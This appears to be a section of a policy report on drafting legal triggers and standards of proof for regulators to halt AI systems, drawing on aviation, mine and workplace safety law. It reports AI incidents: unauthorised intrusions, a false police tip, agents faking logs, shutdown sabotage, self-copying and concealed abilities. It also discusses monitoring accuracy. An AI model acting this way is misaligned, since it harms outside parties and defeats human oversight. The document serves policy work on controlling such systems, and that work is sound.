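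Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the company's most serious cases, four intrusions into real organisations' systems during hacking tests. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had given it access. A red line against unauthorised access to outside computers would have covered all four intrusions, as well as the attack on Hugging Face in July.

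That red line would also have covered a less serious case in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), in which Claude exploited a basic flaw to run commands on a server. Other cases involved getting around fees and access limits, or submitting forms on real websites. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model's task was to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Anthropic had forbidden several kinds of action, but its instructions "did not rule out form submissions", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). A trigger for "unauthorised" actions might miss the false tip because nobody had thought to prohibit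 it.

Escape from a restricted environment and unauthorised access seem to deserve at least as much attention as self-copying, because they happened repeatedly in 2026 and either could come before a system copies itself.

### Drafting a definition

Suppose a statute let officials act when "an AI system creates a running copy of itself without human authorisation". This trigger is short and does not require harm, but it fails in several ordinary situations.

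Cloud software starts more copies of a model when demand rises, without a human approving each one. The drafters could let people give approval in advance, but an operator might then tell an agent to "use whatever computers you need", which would authorise almost anything. Approval would therefore have to identify the computers, and companies would have to keep records of those they had approved.

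The word "running" excludes backups, because they are stored files. It also excludes weights that an agent has sent to a hidden server but not yet started, even though the copy would be easiest to stop at that point. The law could cover stored copies too, but then an agent managing a company's backups would trigger it by choosing an unapproved storage folder for a harmless reason.

An engineer may tell one agent to deploy another. If copying "itself" means copying identical weights, the law would not cover an agent that secretly installed a different model, as Claude and GPT did with Qwen, under instruction, in the Palisade tests. If the law covers every AI model, it will apply when a coding agent installs a small spam filter on the wrong machine. Limiting the law to general-purpose models would help, but also exempting small ones would be a mistake, because Qwen3.6-27B replicated more reliably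 than a model with more than four times as many parameters.

Some tests are meant to see whether a model will copy itself, and a law that halted Palisade's models for doing so would end useful research. But exempting all testing would be too broad. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs of a hacking exercise in which the British testers had deliberately allowed internet access. An exemption should therefore depend on whose computers receive the copy. The drawback is that the law would not be triggered if a model tried to copy itself without instruction in a sealed laboratory, even though that would be alarming.

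A criminal may instruct a model to copy itself to other computers. If any human's authorisation were enough to exempt the copying, the criminal's own command would exempt it. The law should therefore require approval from someone entitled to decide what the destination computer holds. The trigger would then cover human misuse as well as loss of control, so officials could not conclude, just because it had been met, that the model had disobeyed anyone.

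A better sentence would be:

> An unauthorised copy occurs when an AI system causes the weights of a general-purpose AI model, including its own, to be stored or run on a computer, and no human entitled to decide what that computer holds has approved such copies there in advance.

This needs no separate exemption for tests, because testers can approve the use of their own machines, but it does need a rule about rented servers. In the copied-agent example, the British hosting company may have accepted the agent's order through an automatic web form, which its lawyers could call approval. The statute should state that renting out a computer does not count as approving what a customer puts on it. If the agent had rented the server in its operator's name, the operator would have been the person entitled to decide, and it had not approved the copy.

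With that addition, the confirmed copy at stage B would meet the trigger before any harm occurs. The unexplained transfers at stage A probably would not, because nobody yet knows whether an AI system caused them, and no wording can remove that uncertainty.

The definition also leaves out an agent that copies only its control program and keeps sending requests to the developer's model. The developer can cut off this copy by revoking its access, so the omission is tolerable unless the agent has stolen someone else's access keys.

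### Evading shutdown and concealing abilities

Self-copying is easier to define than evading shutdown, because officials can find a copied file without knowing why the system copied it, while a failed shutdown can be deliberate or accidental. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) describes the September incident as a failure of OpenAI's kill switch, but a broken switch does not show that the model resisted. By contrast, OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 7 of 100 runs in a 2025 test by Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, even though it was explicitly told to allow the shutdown.

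A law could require that the system acted "in order to" avoid being stopped. That would exclude accidents but require proof of purpose. The obvious evidence is the model's written reasoning, but Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that this does not always reflect what drives the model's behaviour. Going beyond a developer's intentions also differs from having hostile aims. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, told Scientific American that the agent in the Hugging Face attack was "rogue" in the sense that it exceeded OpenAI's intentions, which did not mean it had developed malicious goals.

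An objective test would be easier to apply. It would be met if, after receiving an instruction to stop, the system took an action that prevented or delayed the stop. Investigators could check this against logs. But the test would also cover an agent that spent ten seconds finishing a database update to avoid corrupting the data. Excluding "reasonable" delays would fix that, but officials would then be left to argue about what was reasonable while the system kept running.

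Concealed abilities, which the AI Kill Switch Act would also cover, are even harder to define as a trigger. The simplest evidence is that a model does worse when it appears to be under test than in ordinary use, but performance can change for other reasons. Air and colleagues found that Qwen models often refused their task as unauthorised access, yet complied when the same task was described differently. On a chart, these open refusals would look much like hidden ability. The law could exclude open refusals and require a large gap across repeated trials. Testing would then take days or weeks, so this trigger would be more useful for delaying a release than for an emergency. SB 53 has a similar difficulty with its category of deception, which requires a judgement about what the model was doing to its developer.

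### Precise rules or open standards?

In *Rules versus Standards* (1992), the American legal scholar Louis Kaplow analysed the choice between rules and standards. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, as with a speed limit of 55 miles per hour. With a standard, such as a ban on driving at "excessive speed", they leave much of that decision to a judge or official afterwards. A rule takes more work to write but is easier to predict and apply. Kaplow therefore favours rules for situations that arise often, and standards for those that are rare and varied.

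That reasoning supports treating reports and halt orders differently. Developers have to sort huge numbers of events, so they need a precise rule on what to report. Halt orders will be rare and their circumstances will vary, which favours a standard. Stix and colleagues suggest it could be based on how severely an event affects people and how hard the event is to interrupt. By those criteria, an isolated copy on a known server would matter much less than one that was still spreading.

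Officials may have less than an hour before a second copy appears, which weakens the argument for a standard. Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit-breakers, like those that suspend trading on stock exchanges, for accidental loss of control, and deliberate, authorised escalation against a system that is working against its operators. A circuit-breaker needs a rule that a machine can apply. But it may not be clear at first whether an incident is accidental, so a sensible law might allow a precise trigger to isolate one server automatically and require human judgement for anything wider.

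OpenAI adopted an internal rule of this kind in August 2026. Its monitoring should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they must pause the run. The company does not have to prove that anything is wrong, which is reasonable when a pause delays only its own work. The failed shutdown a month later showed that the rule also requires a reliable way to stop the run.

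An open standard also risks being too broad. Stix and colleagues quote a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal whose definition of loss of control includes a system that "behaves contrary to its instruction or programming". Almost every chatbot does that sometimes. The breadth does little harm in the bill, which uses the definition for evaluating risks, but a halt trigger that broad would let officials choose almost any target.

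A precise rule may also lead developers to stop looking for the incidents that would trigger it, which would leave them with nothing to report. Even a company that does look can miss some. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 test transcripts and found three of its four break-ins. It found the fourth only because it was gathering further transcripts for METR. It then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of these for closer review, and Anthropic found nothing else as serious.

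A developer that knows about an incident won't necessarily disclose it, either. TechRadar's *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* reports that OpenAI kept the wiki incident quiet while it dealt with the Hugging Face attack, and later began work on a framework for disclosing such events.

Legislators could require developers to keep logs, search them regularly and let outsiders check the searches. They could also make the penalty for failing to search heavier than what a developer would likely lose by reporting promptly. These rules would increase surveillance, because a search wide enough to find a rare escape may also involve reading customers' conversations. A small company could struggle to pay for such a search.

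## What must safety regulators show before stopping aircraft, mines or factories?

A federal inspector can clear part of an American coal mine in minutes, and aviation officials can ground a whole fleet, both without first giving the owner a hearing. Regulators have used such powers for decades, leaving a record of how well they work. The legal triggers for using these powers are short, and none includes a percentage.

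| Activity | Trigger | Who decides | Route of challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft (US) | The official "is of the opinion" that there is an air safety emergency calling for "immediate action" | Administrator of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | Federal appeals court, within 60 days |
| Mines (US) | "An imminent danger exists" | A mine inspector | Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission, an independent tribunal, within 30 days |
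| Waste (US) | Evidence that waste "may present an imminent and substantial endangerment to health or the environment" | Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency, who can issue an order or ask a judge for one | Federal district court, when the agency sues |
| Food (US) | A "reasonable probability" that food is adulterated or has undeclared allergens, and that it "will cause serious adverse health consequences or death" | The Health Secretary, but only the Food and Drug Commissioner can order a recall | Informal hearing within two days of an order to stop distribution |
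| Nuclear licences (US) | "The public health, safety, or interest so requires", or the violation was wilful | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Motion to lift the order's immediate effect, and a full hearing if demanded within 20 days |
| Workplaces (UK) | In the official's opinion, an activity involves "a risk of serious personal injury" | A health and safety inspector | Employment tribunal, within 21 days |

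### How near and how certain?

Before ordering a halt, mine inspectors must find an especially immediate danger, which the law defines as a condition that "could reasonably be expected to cause death or serious physical harm" before anyone can correct it. In *Utah Power & Light* (1991), an inspector had ordered two 20-ton vehicles out of a mine because of their blind spots. In one test, a miner walking four feet from the vehicle disappeared from the driver's view for about 24 feet. The Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission accepted the measurement but cancelled the order. It held that the danger must be impending and that the tests could not show this because they ignored actual working conditions. An AI developer could raise the same objection to a halt order based on an artificial laboratory test.

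The Commission upheld an order in *Secretary of Labor v. Jim Walter Resources, Inc.* In August 2012 an inspector in Alabama measured more than 5 per cent methane, enough to explode, in a cavity in a mine roof. The company's safety supervisor and a miners' representative got the same result on their own detectors. A vehicle that could give off sparks was working nearby. The government had to prove that, more likely than not, the inspector's conclusion was reasonable given the information available, which is much easier than proving that an explosion was likely.

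Two commissioners thought an explosive level of methane where miners work or travel was enough even without the vehicle. Congress had already set a stricter limit for the places where miners cut coal. Miners must leave those places when methane reaches 1.5 per cent, well below the explosive level, because it can build up quickly from there. Campaigners want much the same kind of red line for AI, with a numerical limit, a cheap test and a margin of safety.

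The mine law also has a slower procedure for a danger that is not yet imminent but that existing technology cannot remove. If nobody can give reasonable assurance that the danger will not become imminent, the government can close the area after an investigation and an opportunity for a public hearing. An AI law could use a similar procedure for a model that deceives its developer in tests, if nobody knows how to retrain it to stop.

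For hazardous waste, Congress lowered the threshold in 1980 by changing "is presenting" to "may present", according to the U.S. Code's *Imminent hazard*. The word "imminent" still limits the power. In *Meghrig v KFC Western Inc* (1996), the U.S. Supreme Court read the same phrase, in a provision on private lawsuits, to require a threat that exists now, even if the harm may come later. This excludes waste that no longer presents a danger.

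The nuclear rules are the clearest about evidence. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Orders*, a company can ask a presiding officer to lift an order's immediate effect on the ground that it rests on "mere suspicion, unfounded allegations, or error" instead of "adequate evidence". The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Hearings on Challenges to the Immediate Effectiveness of Orders* (2015) explains that adequate evidence must be reliable, probative and substantial, but need not make the case more likely than not. The company has to produce evidence first, but the Commission's staff must persuade the presiding officer. The officer should generally decide within 15 days. The order stays in force until then and, if the company wins, until the Commission itself has considered the ruling.

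Under the U.S. Code, food regulators must first give a company the chance to act voluntarily. They can order it to stop distribution only if it refuses or fails to do so itself, and can order a recall only after offering a hearing. In June 2026, the government and Anthropic disagreed about whether the company had refused to fix Fable 5's safeguards. A similar step, such as a written request with a deadline, would have helped by leaving a record.

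### Grounding the Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. On 7 November the FAA issued an emergency directive warning that faulty readings from a sensor could force the aircraft into a dive, as Business Jet Traveler reported. Airlines kept flying the MAX, and on 10 March 2019 one operated by Ethiopian Airlines crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people.

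China grounded its MAX fleet on 11 March, noting that both crashed aircraft were new and had gone down soon after take-off. The FAA let flights continue and sent foreign regulators a *Continued Airworthiness Notification to the International Community* (2019) about its continuing safety work. Canada's transport minister, Marc Garneau, said the same day that he would board a MAX "without hesitation", according to the National Observer.

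Britain and the EU's aviation safety agency suspended Boeing 737 MAX flights on 12 March 2019. The British regulator acted as a precaution because it did not have enough information from the flight recorder. The FAA saw the lack of information as a reason not to ground the aircraft, and repeated that there was "no basis" for doing so, Fortune (2019) reported.

That day an FAA engineer drafted a risk analysis that put the danger at more than 13 times the agency's guideline, Shepardson reported. An official later said the analysis suggested a 25 per cent chance of an accident within 60 days if nothing changed, according to the NZ Herald. The engineer never finished the analysis and managers never reviewed it, because they lacked detailed flight data.

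Canada received satellite tracking data on both flights at about 6 a.m. on 13 March. By 6:48 an official had emailed colleagues that the flights had "some similarities", and Garneau announced the grounding about five hours later, according to Global News. Transport Canada's *Minister Garneau statement regarding restricting airspace to Boeing 737 MAX 8* (2019) called the grounding "a precautionary measure". Boeing recommended a suspension to the FAA the same day.

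The FAA followed in the afternoon. Its order, *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), cited new evidence from the wreckage and "newly refined" tracking data. The agency found the crashes similar enough to justify investigating whether they had the same cause, but it did not find that they did.

The tracking company, Aireon, told PaxEx.Aero (2019) that it had given the FAA its data on 11 March, two days before Canada got it. AVweb's *DOT’s Third FAA Review Suggests ‘Lessons Learned’ From 737 Max* quotes a government review in which FAA officials explained that the raw data was hard to interpret and that they wanted more detail. That is a fair explanation of the difference, but the law required the Administrator only to be "of the opinion" that an emergency existed. The Administrator could have formed that opinion on 11 March, but the FAA waited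 because it was used to acting on detailed data.

If the danger was constant, a 25 per cent chance of another crash within 60 days is about 0.5 per cent a day, so the three-day wait from 10 to 13 March carried a risk of roughly 1.4 per cent. One can argue for accepting that risk to get better evidence, but leaving the aircraft in service for months after the first crash is much harder to defend. An FAA analysis from that period, which a congressional committee disclosed in December 2019, estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix. Three days would also be far too long to wait before halting an AI agent that can make another copy of itself within an hour.

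The Transportation Department's inspector general concluded that the FAA's wait "aligned with its typical processes", but called those processes outdated, KTVZ reported. The inspector general recommended that the FAA document how it makes such decisions. The grounding lasted 20 months. In its *Rescission of Emergency Order of Prohibition* (2020), the FAA let each aircraft return to service only once it met the requirements for doing so.

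### Chevron's corroded stairs

In April 2013 a British inspector visited Chevron's North Sea installation and decided that corrosion had weakened the stairs and gratings leading to its helicopter deck. He served a prohibition notice because he feared that somebody would fall through. Chevron appealed, removed the metal and had it tested. Apart from one panel that an inspector had damaged with a fire axe, all of it passed the British strength standard.

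In *HM Inspector of Health and Safety v Chevron North Sea Limited* (2018), the UK Supreme Court unanimously agreed with Scottish judges that a tribunal may consider more than what the inspector knew or ought to have known when he served the notice. The inspector had argued for the narrower view, which the English Court of Appeal had taken in an earlier case, reasoning that an inspector may be right to act on a danger that later turns out not to exist.

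Lady Black explained that the appeal is against the notice, not the inspector's opinion. The tribunal must decide whether the risk existed when the notice was served, and can use later evidence to do so. If it could not, a company could prove its stairs safe and still be unable to get rid of the notice, because an inspector cannot withdraw a notice that took immediate effect. She added that cancelling a notice is no criticism of the inspector, who might feel freer to act knowing that an appeal could correct a mistake. Disobeying a notice while it is in force is an offence even if a tribunal later cancels it.

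American mine law instead judges an order by what the inspector could reasonably have known at the time. The British rule suits AI better, because investigators will often learn much more about a system after stopping it. But Lady Black's reassurance depends on the later evidence arriving quickly. Chevron's expert report came eleven months after the notice, and by then an AI developer might have replaced the model.

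### Fairness when the hearing comes later

The US Constitution forbids the government to take property without "due process of law", which usually means notice and some kind of hearing first. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court explained when the government can act before holding a full hearing. Officials had stopped George Eldridge's disability benefits after reviewing medical reports. The Court weighed what he stood to lose, the risk of a mistake and how much additional procedures would reduce it, and the government's interest, including the cost of those procedures. Eldridge lost, largely because medical reports are fairly reliable and he could recover the money if he later won.

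An AI developer has a better argument, because the evidence about a new danger may be thin and contested, and the developer won't get back the customers it lost during a halt. But the government's interest in stopping an AI agent that is still spreading would probably outweigh both concerns.

*FDIC v. Mallen* (1988) concerned how long a regulator can delay a hearing after it acts. The FDIC, which insures American bank deposits, had suspended the president of an Iowa bank after a grand jury indicted him. Under the statute, he might have waited 90 days for a decision. The Supreme Court unanimously allowed this delay, partly because a grand jury independent of the agency had already found probable cause. A government testing body could provide similar assurance before an AI halt if it were independent of the official giving the order.

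Ralls, a company owned by two Chinese nationals, bought wind farm projects near a Navy training site in Oregon. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) restricted the projects, and President Obama then ordered the company to sell them. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the D.C. Circuit would not review whether the wind farms were dangerous, but it held that Ralls should have received notice, the unclassified evidence and a chance to rebut it before losing its property. The government could keep classified evidence secret.

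Anthropic could have cited *Ralls* in June 2026, since Lutnick's letter contained almost no evidence. The government might have replied that there was no time. Urgency might excuse sending the letter without evidence on a Friday evening, but hardly withholding unclassified evidence for the next 18 days.

Railway and aviation rules show how to stop a temporary order from becoming permanent by default. When a company challenges an emergency order on railway safety, the order lapses after 30 days if the review is unfinished, unless the Transportation Secretary decides in writing that the emergency continues, according to the U.S. Code's *Emergency authority*. A diligent official can easily meet that requirement. Pilots and airlines that lose their certificates have two days to challenge the finding that there was an emergency, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Petition for review of Administrator’s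 determination of emergency* (2010). The AI Kill Switch Act has neither safeguard.

### What carries over to AI

The inspector in Alabama was in the mine and could ask two other people to check his reading. Officials dealing with an AI system would mostly depend on logs held by the developer, and OpenAI's agents faked parts of their logs during the Hugging Face attack. The SAFE AI Act's proposal to put government evaluators inside AI companies would reduce that dependence, though evaluators would still have no instrument as simple as a methane detector.

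Mine law also rests on a long record of disasters. Four methane explosions killed 257 American miners in 1940, and others killed 119 in 1951 and 78 in 1968. Congress passed or strengthened mine safety laws after the explosions in each of those years. Regulators know at what concentration methane explodes, but nobody can yet say how close an AI system with a given score on a self-copying test is to causing a catastrophe. More data would not remove the need for judgement. The FAA had decades of accident statistics, and its managers still hesitated over their own engineer's estimate.

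The FAA's reason for grounding a whole fleet also applies well to AI systems. Both crashed aircraft were 737-8s, but the FAA grounded the 737-9 too because the designs were nearly identical. Two copies of an AI model with the same weights are more alike than those two designs, so a dangerous flaw in one copy is good evidence that the other has it, although their instructions and tools may differ.

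When the FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX, it let aircraft already in the air finish their flights but not take off again, and it could permit flights without passengers for testing or storage. An order halting an AI system could similarly give a hospital time to move its patients' appointments to another system, and let researchers run the halted model in isolation.

A grounded aircraft stays where it is, and its manufacturer needs years to design a replacement. But an AI model may already have copies elsewhere, and within weeks its developer may release a successor not named in the order.

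### Could a factory inspector stop the copied agent?

In the copied-agent example, a British health and safety inspector might be able to act against the hosting company. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires businesses to protect the public as well as their staff. An inspector can serve a prohibition notice without finding a breach or consulting a minister. "Risk" is also a low threshold. In a 1993 case about bacteria in the Science Museum's cooling towers, the Court of Appeal interpreted it as the possibility of danger, though the House of Lords later excluded trivial or fanciful risks.

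At stage A, the inspector could not identify any dangerous activity in Britain. At stage B, test results showing that the agent could disable hospital equipment might support a notice ordering the company to stop running that server. The company could reply that renting out computers injures nobody and that any danger comes from the agent, which it does not control, but this argument would be weaker once the company knew what was on its machine. At stage C, contaminated water would make the risk of injury obvious, but the inspector would still need grounds for thinking the copy was involved. The power would not cover an agent that only stole money or data.

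If the company appealed, the tribunal could consider everything investigators had learned since the order, as in *Chevron*. Investigators should therefore keep an isolated copy of the weights and a record of the server's memory. If they just wiped the machine, nobody could establish whether the copy on it had been dangerous, as with the panel the inspector hit with an axe.

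## How strong should the evidence be for each kind of intervention?

A mistaken demand for logs takes a developer a few hours to meet, but mistakenly closing a data centre could cut off hospitals and banks that have nothing to do with the dangerous system. One standard of proof cannot suit both, so legislators could draw on the several that courts already use and set stricter ones for more severe measures.

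### Five standards of proof

Reasonable suspicion is the lowest standard in common use. In *Terry v. Ohio* (1968), the US Supreme Court let a detective stop and pat down men who kept returning to peer into the same shop window, because he could point to specific facts rather than a hunch. An arrest normally requires probable cause, which *Brinegar v. United States* (1949) defines as facts that would lead a reasonably cautious person to believe an offence has taken place. "Reasonable grounds to believe" is about the same standard.

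Civil courts ask whether a claim is more likely than not, which American lawyers call a preponderance of the evidence. In the leading British case, *In re H* (1996), Lord Nicholls explained that an unlikely event needs stronger evidence, but only because it is unlikely. The standard itself is "finite and unvarying", according to a London solicitors' association's summary of a later ruling (LCCSA, *In the Matter of D*, 2008). By the same reasoning, a judge would need stronger evidence to find that an agent had copied itself than that an engineer had misconfigured a backup, as long as self-copying remains rarer than such mistakes.

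American courts also use an intermediate standard, clear and convincing evidence. A jury instruction quoted by the Illinois State Bar Association (2007) defines it as a firm belief that a claim is "highly probable". The encyclopedia entry *Burden of Proof* gives two leading cases: *Addington v. Texas* (1979), on compulsory psychiatric hospitalisation, and *Santosky v. Kramer* (1982), on ending parents' rights over their children. McCauliff (1982) explains in *Burdens of Proof* that the Supreme Court required more evidence in *Santosky* because a wrong decision against the parents would be permanent, while the state could try again later if the court wrongly ruled for them.

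Proof beyond reasonable doubt is for criminal trials. *In re Winship* (1970) made it a constitutional requirement in the United States.

In 1981 McCauliff asked all federal judges to put a percentage on each standard:

| Standard | Average answer | Judges who gave a figure |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable suspicion | 30% | 164 |
| Reasonable cause to believe | 41% | 166 |
| Probable cause to believe | 45% | 166 |
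| Preponderance of the evidence | 55% | 175 |
| Clear and convincing evidence | 75% | 170 |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | 90% | 171 |

The judges' answers varied widely around these averages. Answers for probable cause ran from 10 to 90 per cent, and 21 judges put reasonable doubt at 100 per cent, which no trial could reach. The judges also rated reasonable cause below probable cause, although the Supreme Court treats the two as the same. Some judges replied that percentages were misleading or that the type of case mattered more, and one had never heard of reasonable suspicion. Judicature's *Legal Standards by the Numbers* describes an appeal in which the majority relied on another survey of judges, while the dissenting judge called the effort to quantify reasonable doubt "a search for fool's gold". The survey is a fair guide to the order of the standards, but its percentages are too disputed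 to write into a statute.

### Proving a fact and forecasting harm

These standards work best for events that have already happened, such as an agent copying itself. They are harder to apply to a prediction that the copy will attack a power station, because nobody can yet know whether it will.

The leading British case on this difference is the House of Lords' *Secretary of State for the Home Department v. Rehman* (2001). The Home Secretary wanted to deport Shafiq Ur Rehman, a Pakistani minister of religion working in Oldham, for allegedly recruiting and raising money for a militant group. A tribunal asked whether the government had proved each allegation to a "high civil balance of probabilities", decided that it had not, and ruled for Rehman.

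The House of Lords rejected that approach. Lord Slynn said that if the government relied on specific past acts, it had to prove them to the ordinary civil standard. To show future danger, it needed only material from which a minister could reasonably conclude that there was "a real possibility" of harm. Lord Hoffmann called future risk "a question of evaluation and judgment", which depends on the probability of harm, the importance of what is at stake and the consequences for the person deported.

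In Rehman, Lord Hoffmann still required evidence for the factual basis of the minister's opinion, and said that a tribunal could reject an opinion no reasonable minister could hold. But the Lords also accepted that several allegations might together show a danger even if the government could not prove any one of them to a high degree of probability. That would help a minister who had a dozen unusual log entries but no clear proof that an AI system had escaped. A developer could answer that Rehman concerned a foreigner subject to immigration control, and that the government should need stronger proof to act against a company running a lawful business.

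American law applies a standard of proof to some forecasts. Under *Addington*, a state needs clear and convincing evidence to confine a patient as a danger to others. The Supreme Court did not insist on the criminal standard, partly because it doubted that psychiatrists could ever prove beyond reasonable doubt that someone was likely to be dangerous. AI evaluators would find it at least as hard to prove that about an AI system.

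Suppose officials are 80 per cent confident that an agent has copied itself, and think a copy would have a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster. If only a copy could cause the disaster, the probability of disaster is 0.8 × 0.2, or 16 per cent.

Now suppose officials are only 40 per cent confident of the copying, but think a copy would have a 60 per cent chance of causing disaster. The overall risk is 24 per cent. This case is more dangerous than the previous one, yet a law requiring proof of the copying to the civil standard would let officials act only in the previous one. When the feared harm is grave, legislators could avoid this by requiring only reasonable grounds to believe that the copying happened. They should not drop the factual requirement altogether, because an official with a frightening enough forecast could then act on almost no facts.

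A forecast also needs more detail than a percentage. *Standards of Proof for Future Crimes and Decision Theory* (Jellema, 2025) cites the legal scholar Christopher Slobogin's definition of risk as the probability that a particular kind of harm will occur within a specific period if nobody intervenes. Officials who forecast a 20 per cent chance of disaster therefore need to say whether it covers a day or a decade. Jellema adds that some legal systems set a standard for how confident a court must be in the probability itself. Under such a standard, a figure from a hundred realistic trials would count for more than the same figure from a show of hands.

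An alarm from monitoring software can be weaker evidence than officials think. Suppose a monitor flags 90 per cent of escaped agents and wrongly flags 5 per cent of harmless ones. If it checks ten escaped agents and 1,000 harmless ones, it will raise nine correct alarms and fifty false ones. Any one alarm then has about a 15 per cent chance of being correct, half the average probability that the judges McCauliff surveyed assigned to reasonable suspicion.

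### When is a halt worth the risk of a mistake?

Whether a 16 per cent risk justifies a halt depends on the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let *p* be the probability of disaster if officials do nothing, *W* the cost of a wrongful halt and *F* the cost of wrongly failing to halt. If officials halt the system, the expected cost of a mistake is (1 − *p*) × *W*. If they leave it running, the expected cost is *p* × *F*. Halting is better when

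*p* × *F* > (1 − *p*) × *W*, or *p* > *W* ÷ (*W* + *F*).

If wrongly failing to halt a system does nine times as much harm as wrongly halting it, the threshold for a halt is a risk of 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or 10 per cent. Officials facing a 16 per cent risk of disaster should therefore order a halt, even though the disaster will probably not happen.

Legal scholars have used the same formula for criminal trials since the 1960s. According to Jellema, if convicting an innocent person is ten times worse than acquitting a guilty one, the threshold is 91 per cent. Dhami and colleagues, in *Instructions on Reasonable Doubt*, report that theorists derive a similar figure from William Blackstone's remark that ten guilty people should escape rather than one innocent suffer, though judges and jurors interpret "beyond reasonable doubt" differently. In civil cases the two mistakes are about equally bad, which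 gives 50 per cent. In an emergency, failing to act may be the worse mistake, so the threshold can be much lower.

The threshold moves a long way when either cost changes:

| Cost of a wrongful halt | Cost of a wrongful failure to halt | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 1% |
| 0.5 | 9 | 5% |
| 1 | 9 | 10% |
| 1 | 3 | 25% |
| 3 | 9 | 25% |

If officials can give odds for an uncertain cost, they should use its average. For example, if a failure to halt is equally likely to cost 3 or 15, the average is 9 and the threshold stays at 10 per cent. Averaging the separate thresholds of 25 and 6.25 per cent would give nearly 16 per cent and make officials too slow to act. Often, though, nobody can give odds. If experts can say only that the cost is between 3 and 99, the threshold could be anywhere from 1 to 25 per cent, and officials cannot tell whether a 16 per cent risk justifies a halt. Finding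 out how much damage the agent could do would then be more useful than refining the risk estimate.

Governments can also lower the threshold by making halts less harmful. Gruetzemacher expects officials to be more willing to authorise drastic shutdowns if they know that society can cope with them. Perez would require hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a minimum service when an AI system stops. A backup that halved the harm from a wrongful halt would lower the threshold from 10 to about 5 per cent.

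The American legal scholar Laurence Tribe objected in 1971 that the formula leaves out the consequences of correct decisions. Jellema reports that including them can put the criminal threshold anywhere from 55 to 95 per cent, even if everyone accepts the ten-to-one ratio. The same objection applies to AI, because a justified halt still deprives hospitals of a service and may fail to stop the danger. Suppose any halt causes a loss of 1 and has a one-in-two chance of preventing a disaster that would cause a loss of 9. The halt then avoids an expected loss of *p* × 4.5, so it is worthwhile only if *p* is above 22 per cent. If it worked only one time in ten, the threshold would exceed 100 per cent and no evidence could justify it. Withdrawing a developer's model to stop a copy on somebody else's server is a halt that would rarely work.

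If an official thinks a catastrophe would be a billion times worse than a halt, a one-in-a-billion chance of it is enough to justify stopping every capable model. Nobody can estimate such small probabilities reliably, so a halt law should require a minimum level of evidence however high the stakes, much as EU courts refuse to accept mere conjecture.

*Bayesian Decision Theory Can Guide Legal Factfinding* (Günther, 2026) defends this approach for trials, arguing that judges should minimise the expected costs to justice. An official with an hour to decide could hardly calculate these costs, but legislators could do so in advance for each type of measure.

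### Matching the measure to the evidence

The scale below sets separate requirements for the facts and the forecast. Throttling means slowing a system down or limiting how many actions it can take.

| Measure | Proof of the facts | Forecast if nobody acts | Length of first order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand for information | Reasonable suspicion of an escape, theft or similar incident | Serious harm is plausible | Until the developer answers |
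| Preservation of logs | Reasonable suspicion of an escape, theft or similar incident | Serious harm is plausible | 30 days |
| Throttling | Reasonable grounds to believe that the system is acting outside its instructions | A real possibility of serious harm | 7 days |
| Suspension of one use, or isolation of one copy | Reasonable grounds to believe that this use or copy is the source of the danger | A real possibility of serious harm | 7 days |
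| Withdrawal of a model | More likely than not that the fault is in the model itself | A real possibility of grave harm that narrower measures would not prevent | 3 days |
| Closure of a data centre | Clear and convincing evidence that the system is running there and that nobody can isolate it | Grave and imminent harm | 1 day |

The strict requirement for closing a data centre is workable in an emergency because it applies to facts that engineers on the site can usually check quickly. British legislators would have to spell it out as "highly probable", because Lord Hoffmann said in *Rehman* that English law has no standard between the civil and criminal ones. None of these measures needs proof beyond reasonable doubt, which should be reserved for prosecuting someone who disobeys an order. Destroying a model's weights should require clear and convincing evidence and a prior hearing, because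 a mistake would be permanent, as in *Santosky*.

At stage A of the copied-agent example, officials might think there was a 30 per cent chance that the agent had caused the transfers. If the chance of disaster from any copy is 20 per cent, the overall risk is 6 per cent. That risk supports demanding information and preserving logs, which impose very little burden. Throttling the developer's agents would need more evidence, such as earlier tests in which the model had copied itself.

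By stage B it is certain that the copy exists, so the overall risk is 20 per cent. Officials should isolate the copy, since no customer would lose anything. They could also throttle the developer's other agents by limiting their connections to outside servers. Withdrawing the model would require evidence that those agents were likely to escape too.

Suppose that at stage C there is a 70 per cent chance that the copy caused the water failure. If it did, the chance of a further disaster is 60 per cent, and if it did not, the chance is 20 per cent. The overall risk is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 48 per cent. That easily justifies isolating the copy and searching for others, even though another disaster is slightly less likely than not. Officials could close the data centre only if the hosting company could not isolate the server.

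### A low standard for a short time, or a high one from the start?

The best argument for a low initial standard of proof is that an agent may spread before officials can prove anything. Perez proposes emergency orders that include reasons and expire after a short period unless officials show again that the orders are necessary. Each order would also specify what must happen before the system restarts and who may certify that it has happened, and affected companies would get a prompt review.

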